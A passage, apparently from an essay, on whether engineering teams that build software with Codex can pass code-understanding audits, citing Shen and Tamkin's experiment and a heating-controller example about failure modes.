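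The audits don't require anyone to have read the code, so a team like Lopopolo's could in principle pass. Its engineers designed the product's structure and would probably explain it well, but they might struggle with questions about how particular parts behave in unusual cases. They could prepare by asking Codex about those cases as they worked, which is roughly what the two best scorers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment did.

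A team can also understand its software perfectly and still be wrong about what the software should do. The heating company's engineers could explain why the controller keeps using the last reading. But the auditors would also ask how the controller can fail, and someone who had to answer that might think of the battery.
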